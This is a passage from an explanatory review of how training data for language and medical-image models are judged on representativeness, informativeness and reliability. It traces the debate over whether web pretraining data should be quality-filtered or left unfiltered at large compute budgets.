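# Representativeness, informativeness and reliability of training data, from foundation models to domain fine-tuning

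## What the three criteria mean and how a general model is adapted

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, such as text for a language model or labelled photographs for an image classifier. People who choose training data tend to consider three criteria. Representativeness is how well the data reflect the full range of people or situations they stand for. Informativeness is how much a given model can learn from them that is useful for a given goal. Reliability is how accurate, consistent and free of noise the data and their labels are. These criteria often conflict, because data that are easy to collect in bulk have seldom been checked. Choosing data has also become more complicated because developers now build most models from a foundation model instead of training them from scratch. A foundation model is trained on a very large general dataset so that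 others can adapt it to many tasks, and each step of the adaptation uses different data.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The developer feeds text to the model, which predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts. The datasets can be so large because the correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

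*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole training sequence for six open language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. In mid-training, it continued to predict next tokens on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The team then trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the results, and training reinforces what worked), merged them into one, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The demonstrations came to 330 billion tokens, about 17% of the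 mid-training total and 2% of the pretraining total.

Other developers use far less data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 100 billion tokens, or some three million samples. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on roughly 100,000 trajectories, which are records of an agent working through a task step by step. At an average of 45,000 tokens each, they total about 4.5 billion tokens.

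*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition. Its working definition is an intermediate phase whose data are more specialised than pretraining data, still mixed with general data, and intermediate in quantity. During this phase, the data shift towards quality over quantity, as *ReMiT* (2026) puts it, while the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples moves the parameters, falls towards zero. One reason for mid-training, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), is that more noisy tokens bring diminishing returns late in pretraining.

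The way developers choose data also changes with the stage. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), reports that pretraining corpora are so large that developers mostly set one weight per source, such as web text or code, rather than selecting individual documents. Fine-tuning sets are small enough for someone to judge each example. Developers may therefore hold the two kinds of data to different standards partly because only the smaller set is practical to inspect, whatever the ideal balance would be. Pretraining data can also include synthetic data, which is generated by models. About 10 trillion tokens of the data behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic.

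### Newman-Griffis's triad

*AI Thinking*, a preprint by Denis Newman-Griffis (2024), an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, presents the three criteria together. It later appeared in Royal Society Open Science (Newman-Griffis, 2025) with the relevant passage essentially unchanged. The paper sets out five competencies for people who use AI in their work, and the fourth is choosing data. Representativeness is the ability of data to reflect the full diversity of the people or situations they should describe. Informativeness is how well data align with the goal and how clearly they show patterns useful for it. Reliability covers noise and how likely people are to collect the data consistently and accurately.

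Newman-Griffis argues that different situations call for different balances among the three criteria. Foundation models, on this account, rely on the assumption that a large enough dataset will be informative and representative enough for a model to learn a wide range of general patterns, even though the data are less reliable. In scientific analysis, reliability may come first. A single application can also need different balances at different stages. For example, a diagnostic model in healthcare can start from a foundation model and go through successive rounds of fine-tuning on smaller datasets, which may reflect human diversity less well but contain more information relevant to the diagnosis.

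This combines two claims, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. The first is that sheer volume makes up for unreliable data in pretraining. The second is that a fine-tuning set trades some representativeness for informativeness. The diagnostic example leaves open how reliable the fine-tuning data should be, which is a large gap for a clinical model.

Neither claim rests on an experiment. The article presents a conceptual framework, reports no new data, and calls for wider empirical study. Its one extended case is hypothetical. A health system with a mostly rural population builds a model to rank patients for organ transplants, and its engineers add records from a large urban system to get as much data as possible. A year later, an audit finds that the model recommends urban patients at a higher rate. Newman-Griffis invented the case to illustrate the framework, so it is not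 evidence either way, but it suggests that more data may not make a training set more representative if the added records come from a different population.

The three words fit together imperfectly, partly because Newman-Griffis took them from literatures that used them for different purposes. Representativeness comes from a study of the word's history in statistics and politics, informativeness from a paper on active learning (having a model pick which examples people should label), and reliability from research on information systems in the 1980s.

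### Representative in what sense

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) begins its history of the concept with Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the Norwegian statistician who in 1895 proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could stand in for a full count. Kiaer wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population, with the same proportions. He chose one sample by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of a surname, so that nobody's preferences could influence the selection. For another, he used census counts to match counties and industries. He compared the sample to a small barrel and the population to a large one, and argued that if handfuls from every part of both have the same composition, one can study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and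 Levy point out that no sample could be such a miniature, because it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables.

Jerzy Neyman avoided the difficulty in 1934 by using the word "representative" for the method of sampling, which must give each member of the population a known chance of selection. Suppose one group makes up 90% of a population and another 10%, and a surveyor picks 500 people from each. The sample doesn't match the population, but because the surveyor knows the selection chances, they can weight each member of the larger group by 1.8 and each member of the smaller by 0.2 to recover the right averages. A typical pretraining corpus cannot be representative in Neyman's sense, however large it is, because it comes from a crawl of the web. Nobody knows the chance that a given person's writing, or a photograph of their skin, ended up online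 and in the crawl, so the data cannot be weighted in this way.

Coverage, which *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) nicknames "Noah's Ark", is a looser requirement. The sample should contain at least one observation from every relevant part of the population, in any proportion. Means and variances calculated from such a sample will generally be inaccurate, but a model may learn more from it about small groups. If dark-skinned patients are 2% of a clinic's population, a miniature of 10,000 images contains 200 of them, while a developer who cares about coverage might want 2,000. Chasalow and Levy find both usages in machine learning, where "representation bias" can mean that the sample departs from the true proportions, or that a small group gets worse results even though the proportions are right. Adding data from the small group to improve its results can make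 the sample depart from the true proportions.

The remaining common sense of "representative" is "typical". It is the most misleading sense, because a typical case can exclude many people. In 1929 the sociologists Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which they chose when looking for a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They acknowledged that its small Black and foreign-born population made it unusual for an industrial city, and they left its Black residents out of their results.

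Newman-Griffis's "full diversity of the people or situations" is closest to the coverage reading, as is engineers' usage. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, many of them in the car industry, and found that they judged representativeness by whether the data covered the situations in which a system must behave safely. Under all these readings, one has to specify whom the data represent. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), on skin-cancer detection, points out that a dataset may represent one population perfectly without giving any indication of how the model will perform in another.

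### Informative for which model

In the simplest sense, informative data are clear data. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) defines informativeness as how well data convey the information they describe. Faults that reduce it include a physician's note too ambiguous to code as a diagnosis and a record stored twice. The framework also lists a feature's importance for the task, which is different from clarity. For example, a patient's blood pressure carries more information for predicting a stroke than the name of the patient's insurer, which may be useless even when it is perfectly legible. Newman-Griffis uses informativeness in this second sense, to mean fit to the goal.

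Xu and colleagues go a step further and make value depend on the model. For them an example is of high quality, in a given training run, when spending some of the training budget on it improves the target objective from where the model currently stands. They typically take the objective to be the average loss on held-out data from the target domain, the setting in which the model will work:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{tgt}}}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

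Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example. A little calculus shows what follows. If the training algorithm takes one small gradient step on an example z, with learning rate η, the objective becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{J}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

A training example helps if the dot product of its gradient and the target's gradient is positive, meaning that the parameter change that fits the example also lowers the loss on the target. When a model already predicts an example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, so the model can learn almost nothing more from it, however clear it is. A textbook page that is informative in the first week of training can therefore be worthless by the last.

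Experiments show that clear writing does not always make a document useful for training. Xu and colleagues cite QuRating, a method that uses a language model to score documents on several qualities. Selecting documents for their writing style gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) but hardly improved performance on downstream tasks compared with sampling documents uniformly. Fixed scores of this kind take little compute, but they don't account for the model being trained. Scores based on that model's losses and gradients are closer to the definition but require more compute.

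They also have trouble with reliability. A high loss may mean that the model has something to learn from an example, or that the label is wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a method, EDCO, that trains next on the examples the model is most uncertain about. One of the engineers whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed treats nearly the same signal as a sign of bad labels. That engineer's team trains a first model on its driving data, runs it on the full dataset, and sends the sequences with unusually high loss back for relabelling. Both practices make sense, but the loss alone can't distinguish a hard example from a mislabelled one. The check is also circular, because the model learned from labels of the same kind and picked up their systematic errors.

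### What reliable data are reliable about

Schwabe and colleagues treat systematic error as a matter of accuracy, meaning how far recorded values deviate from the true ones, and random error as a matter of precision, meaning how much values scatter around their average. A blood-pressure cuff that reads ten points too high every time is precise but inaccurate. Schwabe and colleagues also caution against treating all noise as a defect. If a model will be used on noisy hospital scans, training it on very clean ones can leave it unprepared.

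For labels, the nearest thing to precision is agreement between the people who assign them. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020), in *As if sand were stone*, restrict "reliability" to this, and ask separately whether the raters are right. Five radiologists trained at the same hospital might agree perfectly and share a mistake. Raw agreement also flatters the raters, since some of it comes from luck, and the usual correction is a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

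$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p<sub>e</sub> the share on which they would agree by chance. Take two readers who each call 90% of moles benign. Chance alone would have them agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 90%, which sounds excellent, gives a kappa of only 0.44. Cabitza and colleagues note that such statistics can behave oddly when nearly all cases fall into one category.

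They also explain why several readers are better than one. If three readers each err on 10% of cases, independently of one another, a majority vote errs on 2.8%. A single reader allows neither a majority vote nor a measure of agreement, but repeating some cases unannounced can show whether the reader is at least self-consistent.

Consistency of collection is a separate property that concerns how the data were gathered. Two scanners with different calibrations, or two clinics that code the same disease differently, may each produce data that look fine until someone merges them.

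### The METRIC framework's division

Schwabe and colleagues offer the best check on whether the three criteria divide the subject sensibly, because they derived their categories from the literature. They screened 5,408 studies, kept 120, and extracted 461 different terms for data quality, many with conflicting definitions or none. They used these terms to build a framework for medical training data with 15 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency.

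Two of Newman-Griffis's criteria, representativeness and informativeness, are also clusters in the framework, but reliability is split between two others. Device error, noisy labels, missing values and the credibility of the source fall under measurement process, while contradictory records, mixed formats and unstable distributions fall under consistency. The split is practical because these problems need different fixes. A better scanner, for example, does not help a hospital that writes "m" in some records and "male" in others. The framework also includes timeliness, which has no counterpart among the three criteria. Cholesterol readings that were representative, informative and accurate twenty years ago could still mislead a model today. Dataset size falls under representativeness, which fits Newman-Griffis's view that more data gives broader coverage. However, this classification blurs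 the difference between having many records and having the right ones.

Cabitza and colleagues use the terms even more loosely. One of their research questions is how "informative (or representative)" the training data are, as though the two words were interchangeable.

The 2024 framework listed what to examine in a dataset but gave no way to measure it. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) supplies 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions that can be quantified. Of these, 17 are specific to the measurement process, 8 to representativeness and 4 to informativeness, while another 25 are general-purpose and serve several dimensions. Becker and colleagues warn against judging data by how well a model performs after training on them, because performance also depends on the architecture, the training settings and the test set. This is a fair objection to careless practice, but it conflicts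 with the definition used by Xu and colleagues, who define data quality as the data's effect on a model. The sensible reading is that representativeness and reliability can be measured without a model, but informativeness in its strongest sense cannot, so measuring it requires keeping the model, the settings and the test set fixed.

One measure of representativeness is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the dataset and its share of the target population. It is zero when the proportions are identical and one when the dataset and population have no groups in common. Reliability can be measured by having a second expert relabel a random sample and computing kappa. Informativeness can be measured by fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of examples from each candidate dataset and comparing how far the loss falls on held-out cases from the target domain.

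### Three candidate sets for one classifier

A hypothetical hospital wants to adapt a general image model to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, especially the doubtful ones that family doctors refer. Half its patients have light skin, 30% medium and 20% dark. It can get a million web images that show every skin tone but have many wrong labels, 5,000 images, mostly of light skin, with labels based on biopsies, or 600 difficult cases labelled by one experienced dermatologist. All the figures below are invented. For the kappa row, we assume that a second expert re-reads 100 items from each set and that half the items are labelled malignant in each reading, so chance agreement is 50%.

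| | Web images | Biopsy-confirmed images | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Light / medium / dark skin | 45 / 32 / 23% | 92 / 6 / 2% | 70 / 20 / 10% |
| Distance from the hospital's patients | **0.05** | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Images of dark skin | 230,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Agreement on re-reading | 70 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | **0.94** | 0.56 |
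| Fall in held-out loss after fine-tuning on 600 images | 0.01 | 0.04 | **0.09** |

The web images rank first on representativeness, the biopsy set on reliability and the hard cases on informativeness, but each of these rankings is less certain than the table suggests. The kappa of 0.56 partly reflects the difficulty of the cases, since experts disagree more about doubtful moles than about obvious ones, and it cannot reveal a mistake that both dermatologists make. The biopsy set is twice as far from the hospital's patient mix as the hard cases are, but it has more images of dark skin (100 against 60). A developer who wants better coverage of dark skin would therefore prefer the biopsy set, while one who wants the data to match the hospital's proportions would prefer the hard cases.

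The result in the last row is the most sensitive to the setup. It depends on a held-out set of referred cases. If the hospital wanted to screen the general public instead, the test would consist mostly of ordinary moles and the biopsy set might come out ahead. The result also depends on the model, because one already trained on thousands of difficult lesions would gain little from 600 more. Finally, the row compares equal numbers of images, which is the right way to measure how useful a single image is but ignores the web set's other 999,400 images.

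Following Newman-Griffis's diagnostic example, the hospital would train on broad data first and the hard cases last. The biopsy set, the only one with labels reliable enough to base a diagnosis on, has no obvious place in that sequence. Pooling all three sets would not solve the problem, because 99.4% of the 1,005,600 images would come from the web. The other two sets would have little influence unless the hospital gave them extra weight or their own training stage.

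## The case for breadth: large models trained on unfiltered data

Newman-Griffis supposes that in pretraining, the volume of data makes up for its unreliability. Some researchers go further and argue that a developer with enough computing power should leave web text unfiltered. In their view, a large enough model can learn the patterns of spam and garbled pages separately from those of good prose, so the poor text does little harm. Filtering it out would also remove words, facts and subjects that the model could have learned from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports the most direct test of this view and concludes that with enough compute "the best data filter is no data filter". The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that methods built on human expertise tend to lose eventually to simple methods that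 scale with computing power.

This runs against standard practice. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known open dataset, retains about 2%.

### How the best filter changes with the training budget

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering of Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao guessed that a filter measures only a proxy for quality, and that selecting very hard for the proxy eventually works against the real goal.

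Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found a simpler cause in models that match pictures with captions: good data run out. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular filter kept the 10% whose captions best fitted the images, according to an existing model. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Past about 450 million samples, the unfiltered data did better. By then, each filtered pair had been used about 35 times and each unfiltered pair only three or four times.

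To describe this, Goyal and colleagues write a model's error after n samples as an<sup>b</sup> + d, where b is negative and data with a more negative b are more useful. They then assume that usefulness decays with repetition:

$$b_{k+1}=b\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here k is the number of times the model has already trained on an example, and τ is the number of repeats that halves its usefulness. If τ were 5, an example would have a quarter of its original b after ten repeats, so a fresh example that started with half that original b would be more useful. The right filter therefore depends on how long training will last.

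Language models follow a similar pattern. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of documents to keep rises with compute, from the top 3% towards the top 10% on one web dataset. At 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (the additions and multiplications of a training run), the fitted best share is 10% for that dataset and 30% for another, Nemotron-CC. If the curves are extended, they reach 100% at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations for the first dataset and 10<sup>25</sup> for Nemotron-CC. Both datasets had already been partly cleaned, and extrapolating this far beyond the data is unreliable. Still, the hundred-thousandfold difference suggests that the best share depends heavily on the starting dataset.

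### The experiment on 670 million tokens

Mohri and colleagues asked whether more compute eventually calls for no filter at all. They compared datasets by the best loss that each allows when compute is free:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D)=\min_{M,N}\ \ell(\mathcal{A}(D,M,N))$$

In this formula, 𝒜 is the training procedure, D the dataset, M the number of parameters, N the length of training and ℓ the loss on held-out text. In practice, they trained many models of different sizes for different lengths of time and took the best result.

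Their full pool was 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl from before 2023. Training on all of it would have taken far more resources than they had, so they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens and ran five filters over it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 |
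| Repetition | Documents without too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three rules and several similar ones | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb minus duplicates and minus pages that a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% | 14 |

The comparison used models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and measured their average loss on three cleaner collections: the English part of C4 (a filtered web corpus), a set of educational web pages, and a set of synthetic texts. These collections should favour the filters, because they are much more like the text the filters keep than like raw web pages.

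With the 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered sample did worse than the sets from the first four filters and seemed unlikely ever to catch up, even with 100 billion training tokens. From 330 million parameters upward, the filtered sets led early in training, but the unfiltered sample then overtook all five, and did so sooner with larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss, 3.37. When the datasets were ranked at equal compute, the unfiltered sample rose from last to first among the six as compute increased.

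The unfiltered sample contains every document in the filtered ones, so the experiment compares training repeatedly on the good documents alone with training on the same documents mixed with everything else. DCLM-Baseline's share of the sample is only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a billion-parameter model and might alone explain its worse result. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, about seven times that share, and it still did worse than the unfiltered text and the looser filters.

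The English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, so much of what these filters discard is presumably ordinary writing in other languages. All three test collections are entirely or almost entirely in English. The experiment therefore found that breadth does not hurt a large model's English, but it did not measure the effect on other languages, where one would expect the gain in coverage.

### Random strings and shuffled words

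Mohri and colleagues then deliberately made the data worse. For one test, they invented 10,000 nonsense words of three to eight random letters and combined them into documents. For another, they took additional Common Crawl pages and shuffled the order of the words in each. In the most extreme mixture, the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample.

The smallest model did worse with any amount of shuffled text. At 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the most extreme beat the original sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. Mohri and colleagues expect the most extreme mixture to beat the original sample too with more training, because its loss was still falling when they stopped. Random strings mostly made little difference to large models, though a 20% dose helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

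Surprisingly, scrambled pages help. The proposed explanation is that they still show which words occur together. Scrambling "The capital of France is Paris", for example, leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same document, and the scrambled pages were not in the original sample. The advantage shrank on the first few tokens of a document, where there is too little text to show whether it is scrambled, and disappeared on the very first token.

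### The capacity argument

Mohri and colleagues suggest that size matters so much because a large model can process bad text through components that do not interact with those for good text, while a small model has to use the same components for both. They prove a version of this for a far simpler model that predicts an output vector Y by multiplying an input vector X by a matrix M. The model's capacity is the rank r of that matrix, roughly the number of independent patterns it can hold.

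The data come from several tasks, which are analogous to kinds of text. Each task has a single pattern linking inputs to outputs, plus random noise ξ. The crucial assumption is that inputs from different tasks are orthogonal (they have no direction in common), so one can always identify the task from the input alone.

The proof has three steps. The noise is independent of the inputs, so it adds the same amount to every model's error and drops out of the comparison. Next, because the inputs never overlap, one can add the correct patterns of all the tasks into a single target matrix M<sub>⋆</sub> without any interference. A model's avoidable error is then its distance from that target, weighted by Σ, a matrix that records how often and how strongly each input direction occurs. Finally, a standard result in linear algebra, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, gives the closest matrix of rank r.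 It keeps the r largest singular values of M<sub>⋆</sub>Σ<sup>1/2</sup>, which are the strengths σ<sub>1</sub> ≥ σ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … of its ρ independent patterns, and drops the others. The smallest possible error is therefore

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(M)\le r}\mathbb{E}\|Y-MX\|^2=\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2+\mathbb{E}\|\xi\|^2$$

Suppose two kinds of text have singular values 3 and 1. A rank-1 model can hold only one pattern, and the stronger is the better choice because it leaves an avoidable error of 1² = 1 instead of 3² = 9. A rank-2 model holds both patterns and leaves no avoidable error.

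The stronger pattern could easily be spam, because much of the web is spam and a pattern's strength grows with its frequency. In that case, the rank-1 model learns the spam and gets the good text wrong. Either deleting the spam or increasing the rank by one solves the problem, so a developer who is able to use a rank-2 model doesn't need the filter.

The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover repetition or overfitting, and it can explain why junk becomes harmless but not why shuffled pages are useful. It also depends heavily on the orthogonality assumption, which fits a page of random letters better than a false encyclopedia article, because the false article is harder to tell apart from a true one.

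### False statements

Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital, because the same opening words then lead to two different answers, and increasing the model's capacity does not determine which is correct. They still defend training on unfiltered data, on the grounds that such text is rare in Common Crawl.

To check, they took questions from four subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords, and had the model GPT5-mini judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. Most matching documents did neither. In world religions, an average of 5.89 documents supported the answer and none refuted it. The averages were 2.03 supporting and 0.14 refuting for astronomy, 2.67 and 0.17 for college biology, and 2.80 and 0.23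 for medical genetics.

That is at least twelve supporting documents for every refuting one, but the sample was an easier test than vaccines or a recent election would have been. Mohri and colleagues looked for subjects with very rare keywords, which made the search practical, and few people spread falsehoods about medical genetics.

They also work out when a filter should help with facts. Their model of a large network is a weighted vote, in which training examples similar to the question each vote for an answer. Let p be the share of the vote that is correct, and let R be the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right examples that it keeps. Filtering then raises the log-probability of the right answer by

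$$-\log\big(p+(1-p)R\big)$$

If 95% of the vote is already correct and the filter keeps wrong examples half as often as right ones, the gain is only 0.025. If the vote is evenly split, the same filter gives a gain of 0.29. The gain is negative when the filter keeps wrong examples more often than right ones (R > 1), which can happen if a very strict filter removes nearly all the documents that had the right answer.

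### From 670 million tokens to the whole crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is about one 360,000th of the full pool. To test whether the result held for larger pools, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb with up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. When trained on unfiltered text, the 1-billion-parameter model beat the best RefinedWeb result after roughly one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a 2-billion-token pool, and ten over the 10-billion-token pool, so a pool 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training. On the largest pool, an 80-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text never beat the best RefinedWeb result, while larger models needed fewer passes to do so.

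They extended this trend in two ways. First, they fixed training at 600 tokens per parameter, found the pool size at which each model would just reach its crossing point, and calculated the compute required with the usual approximation C = 6MN, where N is now the number of training tokens. A line through those points, extended to 240 trillion tokens, gives the compute required for the full pool. Second, they did the same with training fixed at four passes over the data. Both lines end near 10<sup>30</sup> operations.

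The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two figures imply very different models. At 10<sup>30</sup> operations, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 40 passes over the pool, while four passes implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The lines are also based on a handful of model sizes, and some of the crossing points are extrapolated from runs that stopped too early.

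Even so, 10<sup>30</sup> operations is about 2,000 times the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a pace that would close the gap in four to five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast, with runs of 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030. Some leading developers also use less compute than outsiders had assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used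 more.

Filtering is still better for a general model that can draw on the whole web, and Mohri and colleagues agree that it matters when compute is the bottleneck. The situation is different with a small, fixed pool of data. Training a 1-billion-parameter model for ten passes over 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, roughly a millionth of the Grok 4 figure. A team building a model for a language with few web pages could already be past the crossing point, though these experiments didn't test that.

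### Tests since May 2026

No direct replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but several papers bear on parts of the claim. In the closest, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed DCLM-Baseline with the raw pool in five proportions and trained models with 80 million active parameters. When they repeated every mixture equally often, more unfiltered text always meant a higher loss. But a single pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over the strictly filtered set. Developers would face roughly this trade-off, because the filter shrinks the pool more than fortyfold. Jha, Li and colleagues think a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both.

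This result fits Goyal's explanation better than the stronger claim that poor text is good for a model. Unfiltered text did better because the filtered text ran out. However, Mohri and colleagues also found crossing points hard to reach at 80 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

Jha and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which Mohri and colleagues had left out. These models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and many recent large models work this way. Their performance began to suffer after four repeats of the data, compared with eight for ordinary dense models, and after 32 repeats they did worse than the dense models. With this architecture, repetition becomes harmful sooner for small filtered sets and unfiltered sets alike, and the unfiltered text in the May experiments often needed many passes to outperform filtered text.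 Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, reduced some of the harm.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) supports loosening the quality filter gradually. When the top 1% of documents by quality contained only 26 million tokens, widening the pool consistently beat repeating those documents. After about 5 billion tokens of training, the best range moved from the 95th–99th percentiles to the 90th–99th. In *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), an extra filter gave an image generator worse image-quality scores at all 32 checkpoints, so the developers dropped it and kept broad coverage. However, their "unfiltered" images had already gone through basic preprocessing, and they warn that the score may not be fair when training sets differ.

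*Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the no-filter view. It divides web text into quality tiers and applies a finer filter to the second tier. The filtered second-tier text beat the unfiltered top tier, with 10.9% lower loss on a mathematics benchmark and 13.7% lower loss on two coding benchmarks. Filtered text from lower tiers also beat the top tier on coding. The pages that developers usually discard therefore do have value, as Mohri and colleagues maintain, but in this case a better filter extracted it. Mohri and colleagues tested five existing filters and note that they could not search every possible subset, so their results are much stronger evidence against those five filters than against filtering in general.

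### Toxic text and later training

The May experiments stopped at pretraining and relied mainly on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss is a limited measure because it reflects how well a raw pretrained model compresses text and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss may also understate the benefit of filters. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), filters that score pages by their resemblance to a small trusted set improved benchmark results without necessarily lowering the loss on that set. Mohri and colleagues did run three easy question-answering benchmarks and found roughly the same trends as for loss, with much more noise.

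In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed the effects of poor data into the later stages of training. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. They hypothesized that a model trained on few toxic examples entangles the concept of toxicity with unrelated concepts, so any attempt to suppress toxicity damages other abilities.

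The added posts made the raw model more toxic, raising its score on a 100-point scale from 41.4 with clean data to 49.5 with 10% 4chan. Li and colleagues then applied steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3, with almost the same loss on ordinary text (2.63 and 2.65). Preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers, also worked better on the 4chan model, which reached 27.5 against 38.9 for the clean one. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left the two models with similar scores, 37.6 and 39.3.

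With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose as that share increased, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues caution that the best share would differ for other models. 4chan posts are also unusually easy to distinguish from cleaned web pages. The capacity argument depends on this kind of separation, and a crawl full of plausible errors would meet that condition less well.

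## The case for filtering pretraining data by quality

The usual argument for filtering is that training compute is limited. Common Crawl holds far more text than any developer can train on, and training on a random sample would use much of the compute on spam, boilerplate and near-copies of the same page. Supporters of filtering would rather use it on reliable, instructive text. Even Mohri and colleagues, who found that no filter beats unfiltered data once compute is plentiful, accept this argument when compute is the limiting factor, as it still is for general models.

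If the argument is right, Newman-Griffis's first claim needs amending. Volume would not make up for unreliable data at any budget used so far, and developers would have to choose between breadth and the other two criteria, informativeness and reliability, long before fine-tuning.

### Building a quality filter

Simple rules can delete pages of symbols or repeated lines, but they cannot distinguish a good explanation from a poor one, so many developers add a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper from Apple and the University of Oxford, traces this method to GPT-3 in 2020. LLaMA's classifier later used Wikipedia as its example of good text. In 2024, DCLM's classifier used answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" together with OpenHermes, a set of instructions and answers. FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset from that year, relies on a classifier that selects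 for educational value.

The Apple and Oxford team built their own filters in the standard way:

1. Choose a reference set of text that counts as good. Theirs ranged from about 2,000 exam questions to 6.3 million mathematical web pages.
2. Take equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from the crawl, and use an existing language model to turn each document into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content.
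3. Train a simple classifier (logistic regression) on these lists to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score the crawled documents from 0 to 1, according to how likely the classifier thinks it is that each came from the reference set.
5. Decide what share to keep, such as 10%, and delete every document that scores below the top 10%.

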